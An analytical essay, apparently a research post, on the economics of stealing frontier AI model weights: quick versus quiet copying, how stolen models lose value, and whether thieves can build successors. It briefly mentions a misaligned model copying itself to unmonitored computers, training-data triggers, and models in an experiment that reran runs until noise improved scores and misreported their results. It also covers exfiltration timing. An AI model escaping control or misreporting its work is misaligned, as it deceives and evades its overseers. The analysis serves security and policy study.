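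The value of a developer's best model rises in steps rather than varying at random, and people inside the company can often see the next step coming. Paulson and Griffin's objection about stakes over time matters most here. Their rule of attacking at once or never applies only when the gain is constant or shrinking. A thief who knows that a much better model is nearly finished has a good reason to wait a few weeks, even if they would never wait a year.

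An intruder who stays hidden and does nothing also risks losing access. Recorded Future's essay points out that intruders usually lose access because the target changes its systems, not because a defensive tool catches them. For instance, a company might replace a server without knowing it had been compromised. Leading AI developers keep adding data centres and suppliers of computing power, so the intruder's way in may disappear sooner than at a company whose network hardly changes, though each new site might also offer another way in.

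Competition between thieves also shortens the wait. If agents of two countries are hiding in the same network and one is noticed copying the weights, the developer will search everywhere and probably find the other. According to *How Shall We Play a Game?* (Bao, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2017), the game theorist Schramm found that waiting reduces a player's chance of winning. But Schramm assumed that each side knows whether and when the other has found the same software flaw.

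Bao and colleagues mainly criticized earlier models for ending the game after a single action. They let players act repeatedly and found cases in which a player does best by patching a flaw first and attacking two rounds later. This result doesn't carry over directly to weight theft, because their players can learn from one another's attacks and reuse them, which isn't how weight theft works. Their criticism also matters less for a thief who expects to get only one action.

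A thief who has been copying the weights slowly may switch to copying them quickly on seeing signs that the defenders are close, because the thief then expects to lose access regardless. In Axelrod and Iliev's terms, P has fallen almost to zero and the threshold has fallen with it, so the thief may as well rush out the remaining files. Van Dijk and colleagues note that defenders try to hide what they know about an intruder to avoid alerting the intruder. A developer has an extra reason to do this if the intruder can reach the weights, and the developer would be wise to restrict outgoing data before starting to remove anyone.

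The mixed plan also means that even if a developer has seen no attempt to steal its current model, it can't conclude that nobody is in a position to take the next one. Axelrod and Iliev warn defenders against judging their vulnerability by what they see when the stakes are low, because an attacker may be waiting for something more valuable. The risk is probably highest just after a much better model finishes training, and the developer knows roughly when that will be.

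A thief who hides for months still has to get the weights out at the end, and the wait doesn't make the files smaller or loosen a cap on outgoing data.

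## How fast a stolen model loses value as new generations appear

The comparison of quick and quiet copying depended on m, the value of each later generation as a fraction of the first copy's value. This fraction depends on what the thief wants the model for and how quickly the copy falls behind.

### Threshold value and lead value

In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo says that whether stolen weights lose their value once the next generation overtakes them depends on what the attacker wants. If the attacker is a country competing to have the most capable models for economic progress, the next generation matters, though the theft might still put it years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. But Nevo worries most about someone using a model "to do something terrible". If a developer's tests show that its model could help with that, releasing a better model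 a few months later doesn't make the stolen one any safer.

A stolen model can have two kinds of value to the thief. Threshold value comes from being able to do something the thief otherwise couldn't, such as design a particular weapon. Lead value comes from having a better model than the thief would otherwise have. A new generation doesn't reduce threshold value, but lead value shrinks as the thief's own models catch up with the stolen one.

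Threshold value can also disappear when somebody publishes a model that can do the same thing, because the thief could then have had that ability for free. Publication puts everyone else in more danger, so a stolen model can lose its value to the thief without becoming any less harmful. Defences can move the threshold too. A model that writes scam messages good enough to pass today's spam filters may fail against next year's. The threshold for weapons probably moves more slowly, because a government needs far longer to make and distribute a vaccine than an email provider needs to update a filter.

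### What a thief might do with the model

Banerjee lists reasons to steal weights, and Lohn adds some specific to China. The main ones are grouped below by kind of value.

| Use of the stolen model | Main kind of value | What reduces the value |
|---|---|---|
| Developing biological or other weapons | Threshold | A free model with the same ability |
| Mass surveillance at home | Mostly threshold | A free model that does the job well enough |
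| Breaking into foreign networks | Both | Patches, and defenders with newer models |
| Speeding up the thief's own AI research | Lead | The thief's own progress |
| Helping the thief's national AI industry | Lead | Newer models from competitors |
| Selling the model to another state | Mostly lead | Newer models, including free ones |

Surveillance is the clearest case of a use for which a stolen model loses value slowly. A police force that wants to search millions of messages for signs of dissent needs a model that reads well enough to find them. A better model would make fewer mistakes, but the force could keep using the old one for years.

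A stolen model's value for hacking is harder to classify because it depends on the target. Lohn told Congress's commission that leading models were starting to give a tactical advantage, especially in cybersecurity. An old model keeps its threshold value against owners who are slow to patch. A well-defended target may have used a newer model to find and fix its flaws, so only a thief with an equally good model has much chance against it.

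A few motives on Banerjee's list require only one copy. Activists who believe all AI should be open might steal a model and publish it, though Banerjee thinks a group without a state's resources is very unlikely to be able to carry out the theft. A misaligned model might also copy itself to unmonitored computers to operate without its developer's constraints, and a newer release wouldn't undo its escape.

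China may care less about having the most advanced models than Americans assume. According to Lohn, US companies are racing to build the most capable systems whatever they cost, while China is racing to get its models widely used by offering free ones that are good enough for many purposes. A government with that aim doesn't need each new generation of American models as soon as it appears.

Lohn also thinks the Chinese government may fear depending on foreign AI, partly because a model can carry its designers' worldview or a hidden trigger. American researchers have shown that as few as 250 documents in the training data can plant such a trigger. A stolen American model should raise the same fear, so China might give it to a few research teams or hackers but hesitate to build public services on it. That would make a regular supply of newly stolen models less valuable.

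### METR's measure of progress

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, provides one of the most widely used measures of how fast they improve, the 50% time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimated in November that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

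A 27-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks would take a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that models typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster. A model with this horizon can't necessarily do everything an employee does in 27 hours, because the tasks are self-contained, come with clear instructions and have results that a computer can score. They come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so they are a reasonable guide to how a stolen model would age in hacking or AI research, but a poor one for writing propaganda.

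Doubling a time horizon doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people two minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take them half an hour, so raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Below two minutes and above half an hour, difficulty rose fairly steadily with each doubling of task length. The leading models passed the half-hour mark long ago, so this matters less for a theft today than it would have a few years ago.

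The doubling time also seems more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a consistent error in the human times could put the horizons off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR's strongest human testers tended to get the hardest tasks, a bias the analysis did not test.

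Naam (2026) makes a broader objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which compares horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

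If Naam is right, a stolen model used for ordinary, messy work loses value more slowly than METR's figure implies, because the next generation is a smaller improvement than it looks. That would make a single quick copy more attractive. But a thief would probably use a stolen frontier model for the kind of well-defined technical problem that METR tests, at least at first.

### How far behind the thief starts

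A stolen model loses all its lead value once the thief can build or download something just as good. How long that takes depends on how far behind the thief was at the time of the theft.

Most recent estimates put Chinese models four to six months behind American ones. Lohn said in April 2026 that they had tended to be about half a year behind the US leaders. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* takes its four-month figure from a Mozilla report on models that anyone can download. According to that report, the Chinese models still trail in some tests but cost far less to use.

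Other estimates compare test scores. Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, found that Chinese models scored 6% below American ones in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October the gap was around 3%, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). China Daily is a state newspaper with a reason to favor a small gap, though the figure fits the trend. These percentages are hard to convert into months, because scores bunch together when the leading models approach full marks on a test, even if the best models would be far ahead on harder questions.

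All these estimates concern public models, but a thief inside a developer's network would look for the best model there, which may be unreleased. If a developer uses a new model internally for three months before releasing it, a country four months behind the public models is seven months behind the model its spies could steal. Banerjee thinks an unreleased model has decent value to a thief if it speeds up AI research, and possibly not much otherwise.

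Free models also limit how far behind anyone else can be. *Red Lines* (2026), a report on the national security risks of Chinese AI, counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable systems whose weights anyone can download. A country with no AI industry but enough processors to run a stolen model could run one of these instead, so it too is only about four months behind the public frontier. The gain from theft should now be measured against these free models, though Nevo's "years of advantage" could still describe the gain over what such a country could train for itself. This would change if Chinese developers stopped publishing their best models.

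### A worked example

If a thief's country is six months behind and the length of tasks that models can do doubles every 3.6 months, the gap is 1.67 doublings, or a factor of about 3.2. If the developer's best model can do 27-hour tasks, the thief's best can do tasks of about 8.5 hours. The thief then copies the developer's model, and both sides keep improving at the same pace.

| Months after the theft | Developer's best model | Stolen model | Thief's own best model |
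|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 hours | 27 hours | 8.5 hours |
| 3 | 48 hours | 27 hours | 15 hours |
| 6 | 86 hours | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 12 | 272 hours | 27 hours | 86 hours |

After six months the thief's own developers have matched the stolen model, and its lead value is gone. The thief is again six months behind, as it would have been without the theft. This assumes that having the stolen model doesn't speed up the thief's own research, an assumption the next section examines.

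If METR's doubling time is off by up to 10%, the initial gap in task length is between 2.9-fold and 3.6-fold. The thief still needs six months to catch up, because the thief starts six months behind.

The example can also give a value for m. Suppose the stolen model's benefit in any month is proportional to how many doublings it is ahead of the thief's own best model. This advantage starts at 1.67 doublings and falls in a straight line to zero over six months, so it averages 0.83 and adds up to 5 (in units of one doubling for one month). The same sum gives 2.2 for a thief four months behind and 20 for a thief a year behind. The lead value of one theft therefore rises with the square of the gap, so a country twice as far behind gains four times as much.

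If the thief steals the developer's next model three months after the first, the new copy is 0.83 doublings better than the old one. The thief keeps that full advantage for three months, and it shrinks to nothing over the next three. The second theft therefore adds 3.75, or 75% of what the first was worth, so m is 0.75. If the thefts are six months apart, m is 1, because the first copy has no lead value left when the second arrives.

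By the rough formula given earlier, if a new generation appears every three months, a typical spy should copy quietly when m is above about 0.54, and an m of 0.75 is well above that. If a new generation appears every six months, the typical spy's threshold is 1.4, so an m of 1 favours the quick copy. At the same m, spies as good as those in the BRICKSTORM campaign should stay hidden, because their threshold would be 0.47.

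A thief who wants only threshold value has an m close to zero if the first copy crosses the threshold. That thief should choose whichever method is more likely to deliver one complete copy, and has no use for access afterwards. If no current model can do what the thief wants, the next generation could be worth far more, and the thief does best to wait for it.

The straight-line assumption is crude. A company might gain nothing from a model one doubling ahead and a great deal from one three doublings ahead, if only the latter could take over a whole job. But the difference between the two kinds of thief is large enough that it would remain even if the assumption were quite inaccurate.

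### Three ways to keep up

A thief who wants the value of staying in the lead has to keep getting something from the developer after the first copy, such as more weights, algorithmic insights, or model answers for distillation.

Stealing each new set of weights gives the most complete result, but it is also the hardest option. The thief must move terabytes out of the developer's systems each time, past any controls added in response to the last theft.

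Algorithmic insights are small enough to get past a cap on outgoing data, and people can also carry them out in their heads. Dean rates their security separately from that of weights. According to Lohn, China has tried to bring AI researchers home through recruitment programmes such as Thousand Talents and through coercion, and American policies that repelled foreign talent have helped this effort.

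Insights are harder to use than weights, though, because the thief still needs the processors to train a new model and people who can make the method work. Lohn gives the example of the machines that print the most advanced chips, which are hard to build even from stolen designs. Keeping one running takes decades of experience that exists mostly in engineers' minds. He expects AI agents to change this, because companies that use them are writing down much of what their staff know in a form that a spy can copy. A hidden presence in a company's network would then be worth more.

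Weights may occasionally contain some of the developer's insights. Banerjee suggests that if a developer trained a model on internal documents, a thief could learn some trade secrets by questioning it. A reader of Banerjee's post doubted that a thief could learn much this way, since today's leading models don't reveal all the methods used to train them. A model built only for the developer's own researchers would be more likely to have learned trade secrets than one built for the public.

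Distillation is the easiest way to start copying a model and the easiest for the developer to restrict, but it can't reach an unreleased model. The developer can close accounts, limit what the model's answers reveal, or try to sabotage the copies. According to Lohn, code that leaked from Anthropic in spring 2026 included a routine for poisoning models that try to copy its product. Lohn isn't certain that distillation breaks US law on hacking, copyright or economic espionage, so the law may be less help.

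tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide the capabilities of Chinese models into two parts. The homegrown part comes from China's own processors, data and talent. The US-derived part comes from smuggled processors, distillation, espionage, returning researchers, purchased training environments and the help that American models give to Chinese developers. They want to know whether China would catch up if American companies slowed down together to leave more time for safety work. Of all the US-derived sources, they single out distillation, because it plausibly matters a lot and is comparatively fixable.

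A thief who wants lead value has to care about discovery, because the US could respond to a noticed theft by closing several channels at once, including ones that had nothing to do with the theft. It could cut off suspicious accounts, police chip smuggling harder and look more closely at who works in its laboratories. These measures would slow the thief's own progress.

Suppose half of the thief's progress depends on channels that the US closes after discovering the theft, so the thief's own models take 12 months to match the stolen one instead of six. For the first six months, the thief is better off than if it had stolen nothing, by the same total of 5 as before. After that it is worse off, because without the theft its own models would have overtaken the stolen one. By the end of the twelfth month, the losses also total 5 and cancel the gain. Each month after that, the thief falls further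 behind where it would have been without the theft.

The figure of one half is invented, and a real crackdown would be partial and slow. Even so, the calculation suggests that a country that learns a lot from American developers by other means has more to lose from a noticed theft than one that learns little. A theft that the victim never discovers gives the same six months of advantage without the later loss of progress. A thief who wants a single dangerous capability can ignore that loss, since it doesn't affect what the stolen model can do.

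### Whether China would steal once or repeatedly

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) presents its forecast as a story in which the leading American developer, called OpenBrain, builds a series of increasingly capable models. China steals the weights of one of them, Agent-2, in a quick copy, but never gets the later Agent-3 or Agent-4. In a related story, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a Chinese developer is over six months behind when the state's hackers steal Agent-2. The theft succeeds but is "not subtle".

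One reader called it naive to suppose that China would succeed in stealing weights only once or twice. In the story, China is a determined, well-funded attacker that already has people inside OpenBrain, and it could also distil OpenBrain's models from their answers.

One of the scenario's authors replied that the choice had been a toss-up and recalled two main reasons for it. First, OpenBrain and the US government could fairly quickly and cheaply make another theft harder and slower to prepare. Second, China was only two to three months behind during 2027, so a second theft would gain it too little to justify the extra cost.

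The second reason, the small gap in months, fits the square rule. A thief two and a half months behind gains about a sixth as much from one theft as a thief six months behind. But the rule also depends on how fast models improve, and *AI 2027* is a story in which research keeps accelerating. If time horizons doubled every month, a gap of two and a half months would mean a nearly sixfold difference in task length. A theft would then be worth more than 60% of what it is worth to a thief six months behind at today's pace, although the advantage would last less than three months. The small gap is therefore a weaker reason than it seems, and the argument depends mostly on the claim about security.

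Kokotajlo and colleagues base that claim on the size of the files. In their story, Agent-3 takes up about 10 terabytes, and OpenBrain closes many of the fast connections out of its data centres, so another theft like the first would take more than three months. This might not stop a top-priority operation with a billion dollars and a thousand experts. American intelligence agencies are confident only that they would detect one in advance.

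A commenter on a draft of the scenario agreed that limits on outgoing data were the main reason the later models stayed safe, but had since become less optimistic about those limits. Developers seemed to be moving towards smaller models, which take less time to copy and get more of their ability from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model practises tasks and software rewards success. A thief might also be able to transfer the effect of that stage into another model using much less data than the full weights. The commenter guessed that China would have stolen the results of reinforcement learning again, and probably a full set of weights too, though a single theft remained plausible.

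The two sides disagree less about China's motives than about whether a cap on outgoing data would hold and how much data a thief needs to take. Neither thought China would keep stealing indefinitely. The scenario has only three main models before OpenBrain's security becomes very good in December 2027, and a month-long operation can happen only a few times before then. This favors a quick theft, because staying hidden gives a thief fewer later models to take. If only two later generations are available, the limit on m in the illustrative case rises from 0.34 to 0.67.

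### What East Germany gained from industrial spying

No country is known to have stolen a series of AI models, but East Germany spent decades stealing technology from a richer neighbour, and its foreign intelligence service kept records. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) uses those records to measure what the spying was worth.

Their data covered the information that East German informants sent home from 1970 to 1989. They matched this information to industries and compared it with the gap between West and East Germany in total factor productivity, which is how much an industry produces from a given amount of labour and equipment. If stolen information helped, the gap should have narrowed in the industries that received more of it.

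Glitz and Meyersson estimate that without East German espionage, the average productivity gap between West and East Germany would have been 6.3 percentage points larger by the end of the Cold War. The effect held up when they allowed for other ways technology might have reached the East. The gain was real but modest for twenty years of work by a large and skilled intelligence service, and East German industry remained far less productive than West German industry.

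A relatively small number of high-quality items accounted for most of the benefit. A thief who quickly copied only those items would have got most of the value, but an intelligence service often can't tell in advance which documents will matter, so it has to keep collecting. A weight thief has less of this problem, because the newest model is fairly obviously the most valuable file a developer has.

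The returns were also larger in industries where East Germany was already close to the West, presumably because those industries had the engineers and equipment to use what the spies sent. This pattern applies well to stolen AI insights, which only a country with its own strong AI developers could turn into a better model. It applies less well to stolen weights, because running a finished model takes much less skill than building one. A country far behind in AI, with a few hundred processors, might therefore gain more from a stolen model than an East German factory in a lagging industry gained from a stolen blueprint.

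The study can't be used to determine how long a single stolen item stays useful. An industrial process from 1975 might still have been useful in 1985, whereas the thief in the worked example gets six months of lead value from a model.

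## Whether a stolen model can help build its own successor

A stolen model becomes outdated as the developer builds better ones, but the thief could use it to build a better model of its own. If that worked well, the thief would have little reason to come back for the next generation. That would lower m and make a quick copy more attractive.

### The case that one theft may be enough

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that developers would build models that could do the work of their own researchers. He thought those models might then fit a decade of progress into a year or less. He worried most about a theft just before this speedup. He argued that China could put the stolen model to work on AI research at once, and the American lead would vanish even if China had been far behind. The models of 2024 couldn't do such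 research, so he thought protecting algorithmic insights was more urgent in the meantime.

The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article, applies the argument to models that developers use or test in private. It highlights models built to automate AI research or produce training data, which could help Chinese developers create next-generation models. Anthropic's unreleased "Model 2", which its staff use for coding and data generation, roughly fits that description. The article adds that Chinese developers could get around American chip controls by distilling a stolen model into smaller, cheaper ones, as DeepSeek has distilled its own R1. The smaller models would need fewer processors to run, but distillation wouldn't by itself produce anything better than the stolen model, since a model trained on another's answers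 mostly learns what the other can already do.

Banerjee imagines that OpenAI is internally using a GPT-8 that speeds up its AI research fivefold. He writes that a thief running the same model could speed up its own research fivefold, which would make it much easier for a lagging country to leapfrog its rivals. But OpenAI would still have GPT-8, and if both sides speed up fivefold, the thief's own models stay as many steps behind as before. To catch up, the thief has to improve the stolen model instead of its own.

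### How long the thief could stay level

Suppose a country six months behind copies the leader's best model and builds on it, so the gap is zero on the day of the theft. If the thief then moves at 80% of the leader's pace, it falls behind by a fifth of a month every month, and the six-month gap returns after 30 months. At 50% of the leader's pace the gap returns after 12 months, and at equal pace it never does.

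A country that had kept a steady six months behind may slow down after drawing level, because following is easier than leading. While it was behind, it could learn from released American models and distil their answers, but once it is level, nobody has released a better model for it to learn from.

Let r be the thief's pace as a fraction of the leader's. The value of each theft is how far it puts the thief ahead of where it would otherwise have been, summed over the months as in the earlier example. If a new generation appears every six months, m is 1 − r². If one appears every three months, m is 1 − (1 + r)²/4.

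| Thief's pace compared with the leader's | Six months behind again after | m, new generation every six months | m, new generation every three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Never | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 30 months | 0.36 | 0.19 |
| 50% | 12 months | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| No progress from the copy | 6 months | 1 | 0.75 |

By the earlier formula, if a new generation arrives every three months, a typical spy should copy quietly when m is above about 0.54. For a thief who can't improve the copy, m is well above that. For one who can build on it at half the leader's pace, m is below the limit, so the quick copy is better. For spies as good as those in the BRICKSTORM campaign, with a new generation every six months, the limit is 0.47, so their country would have to manage about 73% of the leader's pace before a single quick copy was the better choice.

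### How much AI speeds up research at Anthropic

The best public evidence on whether current models speed up AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks on it between August and October. The team interviewed roughly 15 employees and reviewed internal data on training compute, staffing and the performance of released and unreleased models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

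METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's main measure, an index that combines scores on many tests, has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers.

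METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Taken literally, that guess means Anthropic now goes twice as fast as before and would go only 1.2 times as fast without the extra help, so the help raises its pace by about two-thirds. A Chinese developer that stole the model would gain less, because its own models, though a few months older, already help its researchers.

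The two-thirds figure and Banerjee's fivefold measure different things. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why researchers must have sped up far more than progress has. (Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.) A model's capability depends on both training methods and the computing power spent on training. If only the methods are improving faster, they have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and processors to run experiments on. If the two matter about equally, doubling or tripling the pace takes four to nine times as much work. New ideas also get harder to find, so Cotra's guess for today's increase is about tenfold, and Anthropic's staff informally put it at about twelvefold.

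So a model that makes researchers five times as productive is already plausible, but on this reasoning it would roughly double a developer's progress at best. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also says it is plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. A thief who stole the weights last summer might therefore have gained a useful research assistant.

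Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the redacted material included the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check METR's finding that nothing obvious stands in the way of further acceleration. Anthropic evidently thinks its rivals could gain a good deal from facts about how it works, and a thief who took only the weights would get few of those facts.

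### What models do when left to do the research alone

Anthropic's models help some of the world's most experienced AI researchers. Two experiments in 2026 tested what models achieve without such researchers.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a better method for the later stages of training a model. Each had no internet access and 3,000 GPU-hours, about what 125 processors do in a day. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) compared the results with a technique from a recent human paper that neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human technique's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. After adjusting for that and excluding gains from lucky reruns, Owen and Bye put the figure at 15%. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

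Both models also reran nearly identical experiments until random variation produced a better score, and their write-ups were misleading about what they had achieved. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, did not match the human paper even though it was apparently in their training data. Fable 5 did not match it either when the researchers gave it the text.

That last result matters to a thief who takes a developer's research notes along with its weights, because if a model can't turn a written method into a working one, the thief needs people who can. But the result covers only one technique, and Owen and Bye found that recent models score far better than models would have a year ago.

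Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the main research question from each of two unpublished AI papers and gave it to an agent, with six days and thousands of dollars for computing. The agents did all the engineering without human help. The original papers' authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions, and rejected both.

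*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, by members of the team, describes what went wrong. The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, then dropped them after testing them on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day. When their own automated reviews found problems, they mostly added caveats. Both agents finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

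The sample was only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. One reader also pointed out that the study tested the software that ran the agents as well as the model. That criticism is fair, but a thief would be at a disadvantage, because the weights don't include a developer's own agent software either.

The experiments fit METR's finding better than they seem to. A model can save a good researcher a great deal of engineering time and still choose its own projects badly. The essay makes this point with Amdahl's law, which says that the part of a job that can't be sped up limits how much faster the whole job can get. If AI does half of the work a hundred times as fast and the other half takes as long as before, the whole job gets only about twice as fast.

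### What the thief's own developers must supply

The cheapest way to improve a stolen model is to continue training it. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, distinguishes pretraining, in which a model first learns from text, from the reinforcement learning that follows. A thief with the finished weights can skip pretraining and do more reinforcement learning. This might keep the copy competitive for a generation or so, until the developer pretrains a better base model.

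To build a competitive successor, the thief needs algorithmic insights. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in models' capabilities in recent years. The weights reveal few of these insights, so the thief has to use its own or steal the developer's separately.

Training data is less of a problem. A stolen model can write worked examples and grade another model's attempts continuously, and the developer can't cut off access. This removes the main limits on ordinary distillation. Reinforcement learning also needs practice tasks that software can score reliably, and the stolen files don't include the developer's collection of those. Chinese developers already buy some of the practice tasks they use.

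The thief also needs researchers who can tell a promising result from a lucky one. Chinese developers that train models a few months behind the best have them. An intelligence agency probably has few, and a criminal group probably has none.

### Research compute

Even a well-staffed thief would need processors to train a successor. Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and that outsiders had usually guessed too high. A forum user, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, saw this as bad news for any treaty that relies on monitoring large clusters, since a developer that is behind may not need a large cluster. A commenter pointed out that the claim covers "most" models, so the strongest, such as Mythos and Fable, may have used more.

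A run of 10²⁶ operations is still modest for a state. If an Nvidia H100-type processor manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the run would take about 29,000 of them 100 days. At $30,000 each, they would cost about $870 million. According to Lohn, Chinese companies have smuggled in chips worth more than that, so a run of this size is probably within China's reach if enough of those chips are in one place.

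But the final training run uses only part of the computing needed to develop a new model. Developers first run many experiments, most of which lead nowhere, and Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) give an illustrative breakdown of a developer's computing, with 64% going to research on making models more capable and only 19% to serving customers. They want developers to shift computing away from that research, and roughly estimate that capping its share at 15% from January 2027 would delay runaway AI progress by a year. A thief short of processors faces a similar limit on its research.

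Cotra's simple model estimates how much having less research compute than the leader would slow the thief. If researchers' work and experiments matter equally, and the stolen model lets the thief's staff get as much done as the leader's, the thief needs 64% of the leader's research compute to move at 80% of the leader's pace, and 25% to move at half. These figures probably overstate the thief's pace, because the extra work comes from running the model, which also takes compute. If AI did nearly all the work, the thief's pace would fall in proportion to its compute, so a thief with a quarter of the leader's compute would move at a quarter of the pace. The six-month gap would then return in eight months, only two months later than if the thief had never tried to improve the copy.

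The owner of a smaller cluster can also misjudge which training methods work, because many are much more useful in very large runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a method that makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a very large one four times as efficient. Davidson thinks this effect slows the leading companies only slightly. It would slow a thief who can't afford the large experiments needed to show how well a method works more than it slows those companies.

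China's shortage of chips is partly its own choice, since by April 2026 it had bought none of the chips Washington had newly allowed it to buy. Lohn also described the American agency responsible for stopping smuggling as underfunded. So a Chinese government that had just acquired a valuable model could probably get more chips, some of them legally.

A thief would have a harder time building a successor if the victim had noticed the theft. Suppose stricter enforcement cut the thief's research compute from 64% of the leader's to 25%. By the more generous estimate, its pace would fall from 80% of the leader's to 50%, and the gap would reopen in 12 months instead of 30. Building a successor gives the thief less reason to steal again, but makes it more dependent on chips that the victim's government can try to cut off.

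### Who could build on a stolen model

A leading Chinese developer with state backing is the most plausible candidate to build a successor from a stolen model. It has the staff and is only a few months behind on methods, and with the stolen model it could probably stay closer to the frontier for a year or more. Keeping pace with the leader indefinitely would take far more research compute than it seems to have. The state would also have to let hundreds of people work on the model, any of whom might reveal the theft, and trust that its American makers hadn't hidden a trigger in it.

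A rival American company would be even better equipped to build a successor, with plenty of processors and its own insights. But it would risk prosecution for a model that might be only slightly better than its own.

Most other thieves can use a stolen model but have no AI research programme for it to speed up. An intelligence service, for example, can keep the weights on a closed network and use them for hacking or surveillance for as long as they are good enough. Criminals, activists and countries with a few hundred processors and no serious AI developer are in much the same position. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could not have done the missing research for them.

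Later models might be able to help build their successors. Mowshowitz relays Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and is plausibly close to automating it by the end of that year. If that happens, a thief would need a much smaller research staff, and Aschenbrenner's argument would apply to any state with enough processors. An intruder already hidden in a developer's network who believed the forecast would have good reason to wait for a later model instead of stealing this year's.
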